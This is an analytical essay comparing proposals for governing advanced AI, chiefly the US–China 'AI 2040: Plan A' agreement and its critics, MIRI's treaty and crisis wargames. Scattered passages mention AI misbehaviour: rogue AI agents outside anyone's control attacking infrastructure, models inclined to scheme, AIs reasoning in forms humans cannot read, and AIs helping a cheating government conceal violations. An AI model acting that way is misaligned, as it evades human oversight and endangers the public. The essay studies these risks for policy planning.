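Other writers changed the proposal more. MIRI would move the red line back to making advanced chips or gathering enough computing power to train frontier models, because both are easier to detect than a recursion. This would delay some of AI's benefits. MIRI doesn't object to force as such, and its essay opens by recalling a 2023 article in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a similar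 threat.

Two of the original RAND critics moved in the opposite direction. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers better intelligence, keeps investing in AI and makes its society more resilient. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to be enough on their own. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so his approach would be weakest in the sudden recursion that worries Hendrycks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and aim neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace.

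The United States could not fully follow both Mazarr's advice and Hendrycks's. Mazarr wants it to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, but MAIM requires that infrastructure to stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such hardening as a drastic escalation, even if it was meant defensively. A large American programme to harden or hide data centres would therefore be a clear signpost that the assumptions MAIM depends on were failing. Rivals, and anyone in Washington whose plans depend on deterrence, could start watching for it now.

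## AI 2040: Plan A, a US–China agreement tested by writing out a scenario

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted each government to restrain the other by threatening sabotage. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, instead wants the United States and China to sign an agreement and keep that threat in reserve. The team is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes, year by year, how the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The team recommends this course but does not predict it. It wrote the plan as a story because it tests policies by writing scenarios.

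### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) challenges anyone who favours a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next. A writer who can't finish the story has found a serious problem with the policy. Finishing it is only a minimum standard, like the blueprint a builder has to submit to be considered for a contract.

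The essay argues that several popular policies fail. "Beat China to advanced AI" leaves out what happens after victory. The writer Gwern, whom the essay quotes, asks whether, in the year before China caught up, the winner would hack Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the growth. "Retrain the workers" relies on a comparison with earlier machines, which left other jobs for people to move into, but an AI that could do all office work might soon design robots that took the manual jobs too. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AI may find they have no actual proposal when they have to describe the first meeting.

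The essay uses legal liability as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. Suppose Congress has made AI developers pay for the harm their models cause. In 2027, an American company has an AI that makes its research fifty times faster but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company keeps using the AI, it may lose control of it, but if it stops, the rival takes the lead. The law may have prevented some careless products earlier, but it doesn't help with this choice. The team accepts that a supporter of liability who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write another story in which the courts still matter. The two sides would then be arguing about which story is more likely.

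The team asks "Is the world in equilibrium?" to catch wishful thinking. A scenario's world is in equilibrium if everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. Two countries that were racing before they signed an agreement will probably look for ways to break it, so a scenario in which both simply comply is missing something. The writer may let someone miss an opportunity through ignorance or poor coordination, but has to say so.

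One reader objected that the question is useless for leaders who act from pride or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The objection is a good reason not to use the question to predict what a government will do. Planners can still use it to find loopholes, because a loophole is dangerous if even one side's behavior fits the theory.

Scenario scrutiny starts from success and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible, whereas a pre-mortem starts from failure. It also forces the writer to put events in order, which a list of assumptions does not. While drafting Plan A, the team had the United States and China agree to a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer, then noticed that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist yet. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities too. An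 assumption-based planner would have listed the assumption that inspectors can verify compliance, but might not have asked when they would be able to do so.

The team also admits that a story follows one path, so readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of or which ones the plan depends on. It adds that writing out a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is.

### The agreement

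Kokotajlo wrote Plan A with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on an effective altruism forum. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

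In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. The new president proposes joint regulation to China, and the system is ready by 2030. The two governments first take control of the supply of AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. They then find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. All the chips go to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

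Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, at about the level of the most capable humans. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are misaligned. Around 2040, once researchers are confident in the results, governments give aligned AIs the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

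This is a slowdown only by comparison with an intelligence explosion, as Alexander describes economic growth of more than 100% in some years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, lists two further principles that matter for the objections. Companies must publish how they train frontier models, and progress must be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the chips built under it are destroyed.

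To make this possible, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the rival government. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, and it closely resembles MAIM.

### Chips that nobody finds

Each government expects the other to cheat if it can, so the plan needs an estimate of how much cheating would go unnoticed. According to Alexander, "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced, and that a hidden project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

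In the branch of the story where China cheats, its hidden project seems to reach the level of top human experts in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader said this seemed a long time, since the open race is only about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect. The reply was that the project is slow because it has so few chips, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million by the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The hidden project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that open research had before the deal.

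These figures are consistent and leave some margin. The plan gives China about 8% of the world's AI computing power before the deal, or 16 million H100s at the 2029 total. If inspectors missed 1.5% of them, China could hide 240,000, about half of what the branch assumes. But the United States has 80% of the total, so at the same error rate it could hide 2.4 million, ten times as many. The date of 2044 would not apply to a hidden American project that started with that many chips. These estimates would therefore give Chinese officials more reason to worry than American officials.

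The requirement to publish research makes it easier to hide a secret project, because the project can copy every new algorithm. To counter this, "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes getting most AI progress from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy, and using regulation to slow the search for better algorithms. One reader pointed out that the plan sets a numerical target for monitoring chips, 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the computing power has been verified, but gives no such figure for how much forbidden research a cheat could disguise as ordinary work in a monitored data centre.

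### Ten years without a breakdown

Alexander says the greatest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart first. He mentions the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The authors give their probabilities in a supplement on how the deal might decline.

If the deal has a 48% chance of failing within ten years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is about 6%, because the chance of surviving any one year is the tenth root of 0.52, or about 0.937. At that rate, a deal would have only a 20% chance of lasting 25 years. This is the main reason AI 2040 gives for preferring Plan A to Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development that might have to last for decades.

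In practice, the risk would vary from year to year. A deal that began in 2030 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If all the risk came from those two elections, each would have a 28% chance of ending the deal. Supporters could prepare for these elections, as supporters of the 2024 plan could have prepared for the election that November.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson thinks that a collapse of the agreement could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed it. He raised the problem with the authors when he read a draft, and later set it out in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His analogy is a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study it.

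Plan A slows software but not hardware. AI 2040 projects that the world's AI computing power will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, making it roughly 100 times larger, and then more slowly, increasing about 100-fold again by 2040. It also estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The total increase from 2030 to 2040 is about 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten, so an explosion in 2040 would be about 5⁴, or 625, times faster than one in 2030.

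The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column, which isn't Davidson's, shows how much the results depend on the estimate of five.

| Year the deal collapses | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Length if ten times the computing power means five times the speed | Length if it means twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 3 months |
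| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 23 days |

Even 23 days would leave governments very little time to react. Companies would have to publish new algorithms that the governments considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, and each would have a strong reason to go first, knowing that a rival might get there within a week.

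Nora Belrose made an earlier form of this argument in 2023, when she wrote that a pause in AI development was likely to backfire, partly because chips would pile up during the pause and progress would then jump ahead. The usual reply is that companies build chip factories because AI is advancing, so a pause would slow chip production too. This reply doesn't help Plan A, which calls for chip production to continue.

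How much the tinder matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without a deal. Suppose the deal has a 48% chance of collapsing, a collapse has a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe because the explosion is so fast, and the risk is only 5% if the deal holds. The total risk is then 0.48 × 0.90 + 0.52 × 0.05, or about 46%. Someone who thinks an ordinary race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe should still want the deal, but someone who thinks the chance is 20% should not. Davidson makes the same point with more extreme figures, and his case is more worrying for Plan A because it needs the support of people less pessimistic than its authors.

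### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

AI 2040: Plan A addresses the "dry tinder" problem with a threat to destroy the data centres, which is meant to stop anyone from using the accumulated chips to race. Davidson doubts that the threat would work.

Noticing after several days could be too late, because the intelligence explosion might already be over and millions of expert-level AIs could be helping the cheat hide the cheating. The victim would then have to destroy the cheat's data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy the new AI elsewhere. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, and training AIs everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. If a third power such as Europe caught up, China could presumably reach some of its data centres and the United States others, so each would have to trust the other to strike.

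Davidson worries most about whether the victim would carry out a strike. Fear of the other side's response keeps the peace in a nuclear standoff, but in Plan A it would protect the cheat by deterring the victim from striking. Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, since the cheat could quickly build more. The victim would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robot industry, and would lose its own in return. By then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects the pressure against a strike to be far greater.

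Going by his figures, the threat also seems less believable from China than from the United States. By 2040 China has 20% of the world's AI computing power and the United States 35%. Each side keeps a reserve that the other can't destroy, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so China has 8% of the reserves and the United States 80%. If China punished American cheating, its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, while the United States would improve its relative position by punishing China.

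Davidson proposes that highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone could check it.

### Slowing the chips instead

Davidson would reverse the plan by banning new chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments would learn over time whether they could detect cheating and destroy data centres quickly. If so, they could start building chips again. A country that builds the chips first can't easily undo that decision, because it would have to destroy property that many people depend on.

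"AI 2040: Plan A" gives two main reasons for preferring hardware. A small hidden project can steal a better algorithm but not a thousand data centres. Larger models are also probably safer, because they can keep reasoning in words people can read, while more efficient designs may reason in a form nobody can follow. Davidson accepts both points and says he is sympathetic to the plan overall, but he replies that researchers will have to deal with unreadable AI sooner or later, and that developers could choose software that runs badly on a hidden project's chips.

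Some readers went further and asked why two governments with so much political will wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. One reader estimated that if they destroyed the factories and the machines that equip them, anyone who broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to catch up, which would give the governments time to revive the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main reservation was that 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage in a world full of chips but could be decisive in a world without them. The same discussion includes the concession that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The plan's supporters therefore seem surer that governments should slow AI down than that they should keep building chips during the slowdown.

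### Whether the deal suits both sides

A deal has to leave both governments better off than they expect to be without it. Alexander thinks China would agree because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that make the plan attractive to Beijing, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a clear American lead, Beijing would see it as a way of enforcing Chinese inferiority. Davidson worries, from the American side, that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator.

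In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz admits that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but argues that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing, and that two countries with this much to gain tend to reach an agreement. His argument would be stronger if leaders mainly wanted prosperity. NIPP (2026), a US national security think tank, describes the technological competition as a struggle over who organises the world order, and argues that the two countries' goals are "fundamentally at odds". A government that wants to organise the world order won't be satisfied with becoming richer at the same rate as its rival.

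"AI 2040: Plan A" also oversimplifies who would decide for China. One reader complained that it gives the US president, Congress and individual companies separate motives but treats China as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would have to approve it. The reply was that those leaders stand to lose even more if the United States reaches superintelligence first, because it might remove them from power or kill them. That answers the objection only if they believe superintelligence is close, and even according to the same reply, they currently seem to treat AI as merely an important economic and military technology.

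*Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, which red-teams a different treaty, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author expects that treaty to struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. Writers of such plans could test their assumptions about China by asking someone who knows Chinese politics well to write the Chinese half of the scenario.

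### The fear of authoritarian control

Mowshowitz also collects objections from people who fear governments more than AI. The writer Ramez Naam argues that the plan's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' freedom of speech and privacy from government searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but says the 20th century had many such good intentions. Mowshowitz answers that governments already restrict people more heavily for worse reasons, and that Naam's preferred mix of checks, competition and privacy isn't a plan for controlling superintelligence.

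The plan would restrict ordinary computer users less than the word "surveillance" suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that it mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and combining hundreds of ordinary chips to replace a specialised one would be very inefficient.

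This defence gets weaker with time. Alexander himself expects that researchers will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware a university can afford. He says stopping this completely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth, and gives this as a reason to finish within a few decades. If alignment took longer than planned, a government would have to choose between searching laboratories and letting the agreement fail. The pressure to expand the controls in this way would grow every year, although no clause in Plan A requires it.

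Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects less to the plan than most people who share Naam's concerns. He likes that the plan would let two to five governments shut down everyone's AI, including their own, whereas other proposals would let a few governments shut down only their enemies' AI. He doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon, and would oppose drastic controls if he were sure it wasn't. He therefore suggests that both camps agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic, that would make them much more open to a slowdown. In assumption-based planning, these events are signposts with a hedging action attached.

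Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it, since people have quickly crossed many earlier red lines. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which supports his doubt.

### A wise president by assumption

Alexander explains that "AI 2040: Plan A" has the United States make only good decisions, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to cheat where they would benefit. This is a reasonable way to show what good policy would look like. But it means the scenario tests whether the plan is stable given other countries' incentives, and not given the incentives acting on the American government. Congress, the chip companies and voters have their own interests, and the scenario assumes that none of them stops the president.

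Many of the doubts about the plan concern this part. Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts, calls the result selective optimism, because readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Larsen has pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. Kyle Corbitt, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because the United States could easily bomb them.

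A scenario can show what political will would have to achieve, but not whether that will is likely to appear. Mowshowitz's best argument that it might is the Covid pandemic, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions of dollars only weeks after both would have seemed absurd. People who had made plans in January 2020 would have been very useful in March. But Covid shows only that political will can appear quickly, not that it can last, and Plan A needs governments to stay frightened for ten years, through changes of president and while AI is making their citizens rich.

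The authors don't expect the plan to succeed. Greenblatt says that it "isn't likely to happen" but seems worth pushing for, partly because verification and transparency would help even if governments adopted little else. In an interview announced by Lawfare, Kokotajlo discusses why he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty between the two countries that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave such a treaty a 19% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Plan A would count, but so would many far less demanding treaties, so the chance of Plan A happening on schedule should have been well below 19%. The forecast predates Plan A and a year of rapid progress, but a planner could still use it as an outside view to start from.

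### What readers found and what changed

One reader applied scenario scrutiny to Plan A's rule about slowing algorithms by writing a story. In the story, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about making its model smoother to use, but leaves out some details. Academics tell the American AI safety institute that the model also seems smarter. The institute has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about fish near an ocean data centre, and it is also handling complaints about bias in a European model. By the time it has talked to the Indian regulator, several other companies have copied the technique. A month later, a report suggests that the technique may be making models more inclined to scheme, and the institute takes another month to call the president. The president must then decide whether to threaten other countries over a score on a technical test, in a week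 that also includes a war and a speech to environmentalists.

In this story, the rule can fail without anyone acting maliciously, because everyone follows their incentives. The reader concluded that officials could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that chips and factories are easier to control because they are physical objects. *AI 2027*-style stories usually follow presidents and chief executives, so they can easily miss a problem that begins with an overworked official.

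*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related but more general criticism, calling the plan only half of a deal because it explains how governments would see what everyone is doing but not how they would decide what to allow. In the Indian case, the two governments would have all the information they needed but no agreed way to settle the argument.

The authors have partly conceded this point. They had hoped that compulsory publication would discourage companies from looking for new algorithms, since rivals could copy the results for free. An interviewer suggested to Dean that publication might instead encourage the search by attracting researchers who want recognition. According to a reader who quotes the exchange, Dean found this compelling and agreed that the plan would have to rely mostly on regulation. It would therefore depend more on the officials in the reader's story. Hendrycks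 complained that the plan described mutual compute destruction without mentioning MAIM, although he had raised this before publication. The authors apologised and promised to add a footnote.

They have been less receptive elsewhere. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they accuse Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, of seriously misrepresenting the proposal. Krier thinks such a detailed plan leaves too little room for trial and error. In the same response, they call the criticisms by Davidson and Ngo constructive. But the published plan kept its growing stock of chips despite Davidson's earlier warning, and it relies on the threat of destruction to make the chips safe. Davidson's essay is mostly about why that threat might fail, so the main disagreement is still open.

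### MIRI's draft and the first steps towards a deal

MIRI has drafted its own agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China and on keeping track of chips. It limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model and bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using today's AI. Much of the agreement deals with verification because, as the paper openly states, the parties would not trust each other.

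The biggest difference is that MIRI wants dangerous progress to stop until it is safe to continue, while Plan A aims for superintelligence around 2040. MIRI's proposal would leave much less potential for a sudden burst of AI progress if it also limited the number of chips. But the halt might have to last far longer than Plan A, and it offers governments and voters no economic boom. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He still sees some value in trying it, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

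Both plans need far more cooperation than the two governments' earlier agreement on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that the statement was short and non-binding, yet went further than anything the two countries had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. Neither side had to reveal anything or admit an inspector. Davidson's automatic bombers would also fit poorly with the agreement, although they would not carry nuclear weapons.

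Talks between the two governments are therefore a useful signpost only if they cover what Plan A depends on. Washington and Beijing could hold regular meetings about AI, or set up a hotline for accidents, without disclosing where any of their chips are. An exchange of chip counts or a joint trial of monitoring equipment in one data centre on each side would be better evidence that the deal is possible. The equipment would take a year or two to develop, so a trial would have to start by about 2028 for the system to be ready in 2030.

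## Crisis games played with officials and experts

In a tabletop exercise, the players decide what each government does, whereas in a written scenario such as Plan A, the authors decide. A facilitator describes a crisis that the planner did not choose, and players in official roles argue about how to respond, each with a department or company to protect. A plan can then fail for reasons its author would not have written into a scenario. For example, the treasury may refuse to pay for it, or two agencies may discover that each expected the other to act first.

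CNA's *From Exercises to Real World Readiness Enhancing Cyber Response* (2025) describes how crisis games can test a plan. CNA, an American research organisation, typically holds workshops to develop a plan for responding to cyberattacks, then tests the draft in a tabletop exercise with local leaders, emergency managers, IT staff and private companies. The scenario may combine the cyberattack with a flood, or have the attack target the emergency phone line. For one large US city, CNA also wrote a report on the exercise and a list of improvements.

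In most games about advanced AI, the organisers put players into an imagined crisis and record what the players wish they had prepared. These games have had no draft plan to test.

### How RAND's "Day After AGI" games work

RAND first used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. Its researchers ran a version about information warfare six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In 2025 RAND adapted the format to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts disagree about the definition of AGI, but it usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

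In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that RAND chose crises because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop as incidents force the government to respond, so they want officials to prepare for them. People who campaign for laws and treaties assume that governments can also act earlier.

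A game takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. They then review their first recommendations, and in some games also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

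Notetakers record the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the "playbooks" (plans prepared in advance for a particular kind of crisis) they wanted. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

According to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The games averaged about 13 players each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. At the earlier average of player hours per game, even 200 games would total about 5,400 player hours. Several later RAND reports each cover between seven and 26 games, but their counts can't simply be added because some reports share a scenario.

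### Four crises for American players

The table lists the four scenarios in RAND's American series with the most detailed published findings. Player numbers marked "about" are estimates based on the usual group size.

| Scenario | Runs and players | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs, about 60 to 96 players | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already done so and asks for government support. |
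| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 runs, about 60 to 96 players | A Chinese AI system closes the security holes that American spies were using. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and the US economy. |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. |

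Players in the Two Moonshots game could not agree on what AGI was or whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that the players' advice depended largely on these judgements. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

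This calls into question the assumption that governments will recognise a dangerous level of AI when someone reaches it. The threat of sabotage in MAIM and the capability ceiling in Plan A both depend on that assumption. The players were unsure how to judge the claims of an American company that wanted their help and had every reason to show them its model. But RAND wrote that uncertainty into the scenario, so the game is not evidence of how much a real government would know.

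Robot Insurgency cast doubt on a different assumption, that the United States can keep open the options of confronting China and cooperating with it until it knows what has happened. Players considered an attack by China an act of war, and in that case wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. If the culprit was an AI agent that nobody controlled, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly infected data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

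All four groups of players wanted to shut down infected machines but did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so the government might need foreign companies to cooperate. SB 1047's shutdown rule would not have helped with agents that had already spread beyond the developer's control.

The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that players in Cyber Surprise were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to exploit America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested trying to acquire the model. They took these positions knowing little about what the system could do, and not knowing whether China had ordered the attacks, had lost control of its own AI, or was being blamed for someone else's attacks.

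Cyber Surprise supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a government would consider sabotage, but it makes the slow escalation they expect look less likely, because players who believe they are losing their access have a reason to use it immediately. The game can't show whether the threat of sabotage would deter China, because all the players were on the American side.

The Viral Uplift game raises doubts about relying on restrictions on AI models, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, to prevent biological attacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) found that players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak.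 But detection is bound to look valuable in a game about a virus that has already escaped. If the game had begun a year earlier, with a company deciding whether to release the model, the players might have put restrictions first.

### German, Dutch and French officials

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same format for three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 players acted as members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

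In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a model that the players' government has funded and publicly supported, for a large wave of cyberattacks. To act against the developer, the players have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a company they regard as a strategic asset. They also have no independent way to assess the model, so they rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with few safeguards, and the players' influence over FlowGPT's developer doesn't help them deal with it.

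The exercises give reason to doubt that supporting a national champion gives a government more control over AI. The support left players less free to act and had not got them the information they needed. But Shamir and colleagues list public funding and procurement as ways to make developers share more information. A government could therefore make disclosure a condition of funding at the start, when the company needs the money most.

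Players also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or just an unusually bad month for cybercrime, and they wanted thresholds for deciding this agreed in advance. These thresholds would be signposts, and each would need an action attached, since a government that agrees it is in a crisis may still not know what to do about it.

### Intelligence Rising

Players in a RAND game are normally all on the same side, but those in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2017, are split into rival teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which amount to almost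 200 hours of play.

Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as subsidising chip factories or spying on a rival, and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll usually determines whether it is safe.

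Companies repeatedly told governments that safety was important but neglected it themselves. Teams stole each other's research in every game. In quite a few, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. This fits the MAIM proposal's description of how a threatened government would behave, but the prospect of an attack had not deterred the leaders from racing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements.

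Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between players with strong reasons to compete. Games also tended to end better when the teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI. But no team that was ready to deploy it delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

The lessons come from the three people who ran the games. They were supposed to complete a form about what happened after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. To refresh their memory, their colleague Alexander Saeri gave each of them the forms they had completed. They agreed on three questions, listed their answers separately and sorted them into groups with Saeri's help. The executive summary calls Saeri an independent party, but he is also one of the paper's four authors.

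### Whether rivals really have to cooperate

The three facilitators had also helped design Intelligence Rising, so they could have unintentionally built the need for cooperation into the rules. The rule for deploying advanced AI comes close to doing this, because if several teams deploy it, each rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe.

Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe, and a good ending requires every system to be safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70% with one system, 49% (0.7²) with two and about 34% with three. A race that produces several systems is therefore more dangerous than a joint project that produces one, even if the rivals are just as careful. Suppose instead that one safe system could protect the world from an unsafe one. With two systems, the chance of a good ending would be 91% (1 − 0.3²), so having a rival would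 make everyone safer, even if the players made the same decisions as in the first version.

The game's rule may well be more realistic, since an uncontrolled AI could do great damage before another AI could stop it. But this is an assumption about technology, and playing more games can't test it.

The game's rules shaped other findings too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight, and they report that companies usually outpaced governments. An American team that wants to nationalise a company may have to pass extra checks, such as a roll to overcome opposition in Congress, and the paper reports that nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China. The facilitators also contributed to the broken agreements, because they could privately ask each team whether it wanted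 to comply or cheat, which would suggest cheating to any player who had not thought of it.

The refusal to delay deployment is harder to blame on the designers, because so many of the players knew about the danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. A team that waited then would give up its chance to win and have no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real company expects to exist next year. The designers could test how much this mattered by not telling players which turn was the last.

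The paper also finds that China was usually more consistent than the United States in reducing the greatest risks. Most of the people playing China came from Europe or the United States, so this is evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

RAND's games offer some independent support for the main finding. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players who had never seen the rules of Intelligence Rising said that cooperation with China would be vital against an AI agent spreading worldwide. But RAND's scenario also described a danger that no country could contain alone, so both sets of players may simply have drawn the sensible conclusion from what they had been told. The games are reasonable evidence that well-informed people find cooperation desirable and difficult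 in such a crisis, but they don't establish that a good outcome is impossible without it.

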